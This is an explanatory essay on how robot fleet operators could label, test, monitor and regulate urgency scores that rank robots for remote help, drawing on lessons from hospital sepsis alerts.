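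### What counts as urgent

Before training a score, someone has to decide which past cases were urgent. *Scaled Autonomy* leaves this to the operator. If an operator regularly overlooks robots that stall quietly, the model will give such robots low scores across the fleet. Similarly, a sepsis model trained on clinicians' orders will tend to miss the kinds of patients those clinicians missed. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that when an operator's judgement is flawed, their method can at best match it.

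They did collect the choices when participants had only four robots to watch. This should remove mistakes caused by overload, though not those caused by habit or ignorance. A hospital could do something similar by taking its labels from well-staffed shifts. The choices may also have followed real need, since one participant's model favoured robots near the goal, where that person's robots tended to fail.

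Failure detectors don't depend on which robot an operator chose to help, but their designers disagree about which moments to label as failure. *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run. Ma and colleagues object that the robot was behaving normally at first, so the detector learns from mislabelled examples. They went through the runs frame by frame and labelled only the moments from when the robot first went off course. With one VLA, their detector's AUROC for single moments on unseen tasks was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the better version of SAFE.

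Podolinsky and colleagues take almost the opposite approach, labelling every moment before the failure as a warning and discarding everything after it. They do this because a detector trained on robots that have already failed learns to recognize failure itself rather than what leads to it. When they also labelled the moments after the failure as warnings, early detection got much worse on their largest set of tasks.

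Ma and colleagues want a detector to recognise that a robot is failing now, while Podolinsky and colleagues want it to predict that the robot will fail. Prediction, if it works, is more useful to a remote operator with a queue. But a detector trained on runs labelled as failures from their first second may partly learn which tasks are hard, and an alarm based on that gives the operator little information about what is going wrong.

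Some robots go off course, recover and finish the task. An alarm raised while the robot is off course counts as false if researchers score the whole run, because the run succeeded, but as correct if they score each moment. An operator might call the alarm unnecessary, since the robot recovered without help.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) labels a request as worthwhile if help makes a difference, which is closer to what a fleet needs. Its robots explore an area, and the training data record how much progress a robot made after a person intervened and how well it could progress alone. Swamy and colleagues similarly defined the ideal choice in their simulations as the robot that would gain most from having the person in control. This gain is hard to measure in real records because nobody can see how the same robot would have done without help.

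| Source of the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The robot the operator chose | Repeats the operator's oversights |
| Every moment of a failed run | Includes moments when nothing was wrong |
| Moments after the robot went off course | Teaches recognition more than prediction |
| Moments before the failure | May reflect how hard the task is |
| Progress after a person helped | Can't show what would have happened without help |

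Labels of success and failure also omit how serious each failure is. A robot that misses a plate with a toy mushroom and a robot that blocks a fire exit would each count as one failure. A detector trained on such labels estimates how likely a failure is, but ranking a fleet by urgency also requires an estimate of how much harm the failure would do.

### Few outside tests

Robot researchers test each other's detectors, but usually to show that their own is better. *SAFE* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for one version of its detector on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, an openly available VLA. Ma and colleagues got 0.54 for the same version and VLA, though they trained the detector on three tasks instead of seven. Their own detector was also close to guessing in that test, with 0.50 for one version and 0.56 for the other. That detector later did poorly in the comparison by Podolinsky and colleagues, who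 had to rebuild it from the paper because no code was public. Either the detector doesn't transfer well or the rebuilt version differs from the original.

*FailBench* (2026) comes closer to external validation. It tests 13 failure detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, with different robots, cameras and tasks. Most earlier test sets came from a single project, so a good result applies only to one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure. The detectors in *FailBench* judge from images whether a task succeeded, which is easier than predicting failure. The paper links their errors to trouble telling physical contact from the broad movement of objects.

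That weakness could also affect the labels that researchers use to test other detectors. Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to mark when each failure began in the videos, for about one cent per failed run. Bad grasps, the most common failure on their real arm, depend on this kind of contact. Moving the marked times one or two seconds later didn't change VLA-TuG's rank on their largest simulated set of tasks, but on the real arm a one-second change put SAFE ahead of it.

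*SAFE* lists as open questions how well a detector built for one kind of robot works on another and whether detectors trained in simulation work on real machines.

The research literature appears to contain no outside test of a commercial robot triage score. Companies may have tested theirs privately, but without published results a city or a customer can't tell how many urgent cases such a score misses.

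## How to test an urgency score for a robot fleet

A robot company can test its urgency score with methods that hospitals already use, and do most of the testing before any operator relies on the score. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because a score that fails one of them doesn't need the more demanding ones.

### An invented fleet

Suppose a company scores 1,000 robots once a minute during a 12-hour shift, producing 720,000 scores, and 100 urgent events occur during the shift. For simplicity, each event lasts one scored minute, and an alert counts as true only if it comes in that minute. The software catches 80 of the events, and an operator spends 3 minutes on each alert.

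| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 80 |
| Missed events | 20 | 20 |
| False alerts | about 720 | about 7,200 |
| PPV | 10% | 1.1% |
| NNE | 10 | 91 |
| Operators kept busy | 3 to 4 | about 30 |

A specificity of 99% would be very good for a sepsis alert. Here only 1 score in 7,200 comes from an urgent minute, so alerts with the same specificity would keep about 30 people busy, almost entirely with robots that need no help.

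The last row is the average number of operators needed, calculated as the number of alerts times 3 minutes, divided by the 720 minutes in the shift. A company that put only that many people on duty would leave robots waiting. If alerts arrive independently and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 3 minutes with four operators on duty and 10 seconds with six.

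Both columns have the same sensitivity, but a company that lowered its threshold to get from the first to the second would normally catch more events. If it caught 90 instead of 80, it would get about 650 more false alerts for each extra event, which would take up 32 hours of operators' time.

### Defining urgency without looking at the operators

The company first has to decide what counts as an urgent event. Labels based on operators' choices repeat the operators' oversights, so the company needs events that happen, or would happen, no matter who is watching. For a robotaxi, these could include hitting someone, blocking an emergency vehicle, or being stuck in a traffic lane for two minutes. California's regulator already uses a criterion close to the last one.

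Each event also needs a deadline, the last moment at which an answer could have prevented the harm. An alert after the deadline counts as a miss, even if it comes before anyone phones to complain.

A robot's logs won't contain every event. During the San Francisco blackout, the cars had no record that an ambulance was late, so a company would also need dispatchers' records and calls from the public. When identifying an event requires judgement, reviewers should watch the recording without seeing the score or what the operator did.

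Checking a random sample of unflagged robots by hand cannot replace this work. At 99.9% specificity, the invented fleet has 20 missed events among about 719,200 unflagged minutes, so a reviewer would have to watch about 36,000 minutes of recordings, on average, to find one.

### A silent run measured in events

The company can then run the score in silent mode while operators work as before. How long this takes depends on how often events occur. If the score catches 80 of 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 71% to 87%. If it catches four of five events at a quiet depot, the interval is about 28% to 99%, which is too wide to be of much use. Collecting enough events might take a day in a busy city and months at the depot.

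During a silent run, operators still rescue robots that request help, so some failures that the score would have flagged never happen. The run therefore measures what the score could add to the existing system, which is more useful to a company deciding whether to switch the score on.

The company should count every score, since counting only one result per robot would hide most of the false alerts. Suppose the 100 events happen to 100 different robots and any alert during the shift counts as a catch. At 99% specificity, almost every robot has at least one false alert in 12 hours, so the software appears to catch all 100 events, with a PPV of 10% instead of 1.1%.

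### Thresholds when sites share operators

Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems, so a robot company should expect its sites to differ too. But the reason for choosing a threshold is different, because a ward's alerts go to its own staff, while a fleet's operators often cover every city. Three minutes of an operator's time is worth the same wherever the robot is.

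If the possible harm is similar, the company should alert at the same level of risk everywhere, which may require a different score threshold in each city. If 1 in 20 of the lowest-scoring alerts is true in one city and 1 in 200 in another, operators would find about ten events instead of one by moving 200 checks from the second city to the first.

A site's average results can also hide groups for which the score works badly. Wong and colleagues checked Epic's model separately by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that its performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. A fleet operator could check its score separately by neighbourhood, weather, time of day and type of robot. Otherwise, the company might not notice that people in one part of a city wait longer for someone to move a stuck car.

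### Robots without a score

The silent run should include a list of robots that had no score when something went wrong. Hospital studies often leave such cases out. In the Tufts test of Epic's model, Tuttle and colleagues excluded 87 of 31,951 hospitalisations because scores were missing for more than an hour or two. That is a tiny share, and nurses can still see a patient whose scores stop, but a robot without a score may have nobody watching it.

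A robot whose scores stop may have lost its connection, its power or its main computer, so a missing score can be a sign of an emergency. If the invented fleet had 25 more urgent events among robots that were sending no data, the software would have caught 80 of 125 urgent events, or 64%. The company could add a separate alert for any robot that has been out of contact for a certain time, but it would have to count those alerts in the operators' workload.

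### A simple rule with the same number of alerts

At Yale, Edelson and colleagues found that a score nurses can add up by hand did better than two commercial products. The equivalent for a robot might be an alert whenever it stands still for 90 seconds where it should be moving.

For a fair comparison, the company should adjust both methods until they raise the same number of alerts, such as 800 a shift. If the simple rule then catches 70 events a shift and the software catches 80, the company should weigh the ten extra events against the software's cost. It should also compare the order in which operators would have answered the robots under each method and under the existing first-come, first-served queue.

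A company that prefers the software still has a reason to keep the simple rule. The rule needs only a robot's location and a clock, so it may keep working after a change that makes the software unreliable.

### Rehearsing a surge

Ordinary shifts are a poor guide to a bad one. The four operators in the invented fleet can handle 80 alerts an hour and usually receive about 67, so they have room for about 13 more an hour. If a power cut set off 300 extra alerts while the usual ones kept arriving, the operators would need more than 22 hours to clear the backlog.

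The company can rehearse this by feeding recorded or edited data from hundreds of robots to the operators' real screens. The rehearsal should include lost connections and calls from emergency services, and should have a cause that the staff haven't prepared for. The company should also plant some requests that operators ought to reject, because operators in a hurry may approve a manoeuvre they would otherwise refuse. It should report the longest waits for urgent robots as well as the average.

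Operators in a rehearsal will know that no real ambulance is waiting, so they may be calmer than they would be in a crisis. A rehearsal is therefore stronger evidence when it shows that a system is too slow than when it shows that the system is fast enough.

### Randomising whole shifts

A score that passes these tests may still not help, as the hospital trials showed. To measure its benefit, the company needs to compare operators who have the score with operators who don't.

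Randomising individual robots would give the wrong answer because they share the same operators. If operators answer the ranked robots first, the unranked ones wait longer than before, and that extra delay inflates the score's apparent benefit. The company could instead randomise whole shifts, turning the ranking on for every robot in some shifts and off in others. It should let any backlog clear before each shift begins. Operators may still carry habits from one kind of shift to the other, which would make the score look less useful than it is.

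If 30% of urgent events end in harm without the ranking, and the company wants to detect a fall to 24%, it needs about 860 events in each group, or 18 shifts in all. Events with a common cause add less information than separate ones, so a real trial would take longer, but probably far less than the 21 months of the SCREEN sepsis trial.

The trial must test the display that the company will use. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two studies of one model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A randomised trial used an "assistive" version of the tool and a before-and-after study used a "directive" one, with very different results. Their designs also differed, so the studies can't isolate the effect of the display, but a company shouldn't assume that results from a trial of a coloured dot apply to a pop-up that recommends an action.

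### Monitoring after launch

Hospitals can track a score with control charts, which show when a figure moves outside its normal range. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) note in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that many of these methods come from manufacturing, where data are much more uniform than in a hospital. Data from a fleet of identical robots fall somewhere between the two in uniformity.

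A drop in sensitivity is easier to see in the number of missed events than in the number of alerts. If the invented fleet's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, alerts would drop only from 800 to 780, which looks like chance, but missed events would double from 20 to 40. The company therefore has to keep recording missed events after launch, even if it is tempted to stop once the score seems to work.

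Serious injuries should be too rare to reveal a problem quickly. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an outcome that arrives sooner, such as 5-day survival when the model predicts 30-day survival. For robots, the company could track near misses and blocked lanes, as long as it checks occasionally that they still correlate with serious harm.

### When a rescue looks like a false alert

Once operators act on alerts, the records no longer show accurately how well the score works. Suppose the invented fleet goes live at 99.9% specificity, and operators prevent 60 of the 80 failures the software flags.

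| | Without any rescues | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by a failure | 80 | 20 |
| Alerts not followed by a failure | 720 | 780 |
| Failures without an alert | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| PPV | 10% | 2.5% |

The software is as good as before, but each rescue makes a true alert look false in the records. If operators prevented all 80 failures, the measured sensitivity would be zero. A manager who trusted the records might switch off a score that was helping operators prevent 80 failures a shift.

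Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a simulation they first presented in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They kept the predictions of a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86, but supposed that some untreated patients with alerts received treatment and that it prevented some of the bad outcomes. As treatment and its success became more likely, the apparent AUROC fell to 0.24, which is far worse than guessing, because the remaining bad outcomes were mostly in patients with low scores.

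Retraining the software on the company's records can make the damage permanent, because the new version will learn that robots in these situations seldom fail and may stop flagging them. Akhil Vaid of Mount Sinai in New York, whose team simulated the problem in critical care, warned in Medical Xpress (2023) about the effects of medical records reflecting changes that a model has caused.

### Estimating what would have happened

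The most direct remedy is to withhold some alerts at random and see how those cases turn out. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff depend on a tool, withholding its output could put patients at risk. A robot company can safely withhold alerts when the worst result is a late parcel. If the company running the invented fleet withheld 5% of its alerts, it would withhold about four true ones a shift and need 25 shifts to collect 100. But it could never withhold alerts about people in danger, so this method can't measure accuracy for the events that matter most.

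Replay avoids that risk because the company runs the new score on stored data. It checks what the score would have flagged before an operator stepped in. After that, the recording shows a robot that had help, so the company can't tell whether the robot would have failed alone.

A simulator can continue from that point without the help. The result depends on how accurately it models pedestrians, traffic and the robot. The company can check this accuracy by simulating cases in which nobody intervened and comparing the results with what happened. If the simulator predicts 50 failures in 100 such cases and only 30 occurred, it will overestimate the number of rescues.

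In a staged rollout, a company can compare sites that have the score with sites still waiting for it. This works only until the last site switches over, and a software update that reaches all sites during the rollout can confound the comparison. The company could also compare robots just above the alert threshold with those just below it, as *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* did with patients at Stanford. This doesn't require withholding alerts, but the company would learn little about robots with very high scores.

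Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that uses the live records. In terms of the fleet, it amounts to:

PPV = (failures after alerts + failures prevented) ÷ alerts

With 20 failures, 60 prevented failures and 800 alerts, the calculated PPV is (20 + 60) / 800, which is the true 10%. But the company can't observe the 60 prevented failures directly. Suppose operators stepped in 200 times a shift before the score and 500 times after it, and each extra intervention prevents a failure 20% of the time. The score then prevents 300 × 0.2 = 60 failures. If the company overestimates that rate as 25%, it will credit the score with preventing 75 failures and calculate a PPV of about 12%.

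In simulations with a million patients, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and PPV stayed close to the true values. But the simulations met the method's assumptions, and real data may not. The method requires a sound estimate of how much an intervention helps, and nobody can test whether that estimate has left out something important. It also covers only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it would need more work before it could handle a robot that gets a new score every minute.

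Another assumption is that an alert affects only the patient it is about. If so, the number of failures among unflagged cases stays accurate after launch. This may not hold for a robot fleet, because while operators answer flagged robots, the others wait longer and may fail more often. The company should compare unflagged robots before and after launch, as Kaiser Permanente's researchers did with patients who never set off an alert.

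Tracking total harm instead of accuracy would avoid these calculations, but if harm didn't fall, the company couldn't tell whether the score or the response to it was at fault.

### Where robots differ from patients

Unlike a patient with sepsis, a robot can often stop and wait. Where stopping is safe, lead time matters less than in a hospital, and a missed alert may only cause a delay. This applies to a delivery robot at the edge of a wide pavement. It applies much less to a car in a traffic lane, since stopped cars were the main problem in the blackout, and not at all to a drone that is low on battery.

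Robots also record far more than hospitals do, and a company can run the same recording through ten different scores. This strengthens the case for outside testing, because testing on recordings is cheaper and harms nobody. A hospital also has duties to the patient whose alert it withholds, while a company has duties only to the people around the robot and the customers who depend on it.

Hospital alerts are a weaker guide for robot arms, which can fail within seconds of starting a task. If a failure takes five seconds and the software scores each robot once a minute, a score has only about a 1 in 12 chance of falling within those five seconds. Even if the alert were perfect, an operator would still need time to respond. Only the robot's own software can prevent failures like these, so the urgency score should determine which robots get help after they have stopped.

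The hospitals' experience with COVID-19 is more relevant to robot fleets because the robots share software. Patients seldom all get worse at once, but robots with the same fault can all fail at the same kind of junction. Federal regulators are investigating nearly 2,900 Waymo cars because reports of them illegally passing stopped school buses continued after a software fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Test results from a thousand robots running one program are therefore less independent than results from a thousand patients.

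Many events with the same cause can make a score look better than it is. Suppose 60 of a fleet's 100 events come from one software fault, and the score catches all 60 but only 20 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 80%. If engineers fix the fault, the robots become much safer, but the score's sensitivity falls to 50%. The company should therefore group events by cause and repeat its tests after each major update, including updates that improve the robots.

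The lack of a nurse may be the most important difference between a fleet and a ward. At Michigan, staff promptly treated most of the patients whom Epic's first model missed. A robot that the score misses may have nobody nearby who knows how to help or whom to call. High sensitivity is therefore worth more in a fleet than on a ward, and so is a second way to find trouble, such as a staffed hotline.

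Operators could also make rounds. If one person looked at each of the 1,000 robots for 10 seconds, a full round would take about 2 hours and 50 minutes, so they would see each robot about four times in a shift. Rounds are too slow for emergencies, but they would find robots that had been stuck for hours and give the company an independent count of misses.

Rounds would also counter automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, warns in its guidance on clinical software that people may fail to act because nothing prompted them to, and that urgency makes the bias worse. The guidance cites a 2004 paper by Missy Cummings, the engineer who, after the blackout, called for regulation of remote assistance.

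### What US regulators require

In January 2026 the FDA revised that guidance, which explains when software counts as a medical device. US law exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations, provided they can review the reasons. The FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time to do this in an emergency. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alert is therefore a medical device, as is software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings.

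Whether the FDA enforces its device rules on predictive software can depend on how far ahead the software predicts. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them on some software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but it does if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA's commissioner presented the revised policy as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but the law firm Covington (2026) concluded that it kept many existing policies and wasn't a fundamental change.

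The guidance isn't binding, and hospitals used sepsis alerts for years without clearance. In May 2026 Bayesian Health, the company that licensed TREWS, announced the first FDA clearance for software that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. Its press release in Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, says such tools had "historically sat outside FDA oversight". The company benefits from describing its rivals this way, but if its clearance was the first, Epic's second model had reached hundreds of hospitals without a clearance of this kind.

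Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres both develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Robot companies that build their own urgency scores are in a similar position, because there is no outside buyer to ask for test results.

The rules for driverless vehicles cover the cars and remote staff more than the software that ranks requests. California's Department of Motor Vehicles updated its regulations on 28 April 2026, the biggest change since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026). Remote staff now need set qualifications and training, and companies must report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, as the department explains in *New Autonomous Vehicle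 Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, area or speed, or the weather in which its cars may run.

The reports on immobilised vehicles are the closest thing to the independent record of events that a test needs. They will vary, because reporting duties depend on the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Inside Global Tech. Companies must also answer police notices of alleged traffic violations within 72 hours. Philip Koopman told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but he saw some merit in the argument that keeping score is enough to change its behaviour.

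Federal crash reports cover remote assistance only when it ends in a crash. One of Tesla's recent reports was for a collision classified as involving a remote operator, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. A car that blocked an ambulance without hitting anything might never appear in these reports.

New federal rules may follow. The road safety regulator plans to ask for public comment on repeatable tests for automated driving and on measures that would predict and track safety, according to the government's Unified Agenda. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is also working on requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road. Both plans focus on driving, but a bill that Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March would set standards for delays and staff qualifications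 in remote assistance, along with reporting requirements.

Even complete figures on how often staff help the cars would not show whether a company's urgency score works. A low number could mean that the cars rarely need help, or that the threshold is so high that many cars that need help don't get it. Outsiders would also need the number of urgent events, counted under a common definition, and the share that the score flagged before the deadline. The longest waits and the number of events among unscored robots would show where the system fails. A company could publish all of these figures without revealing how its software works.
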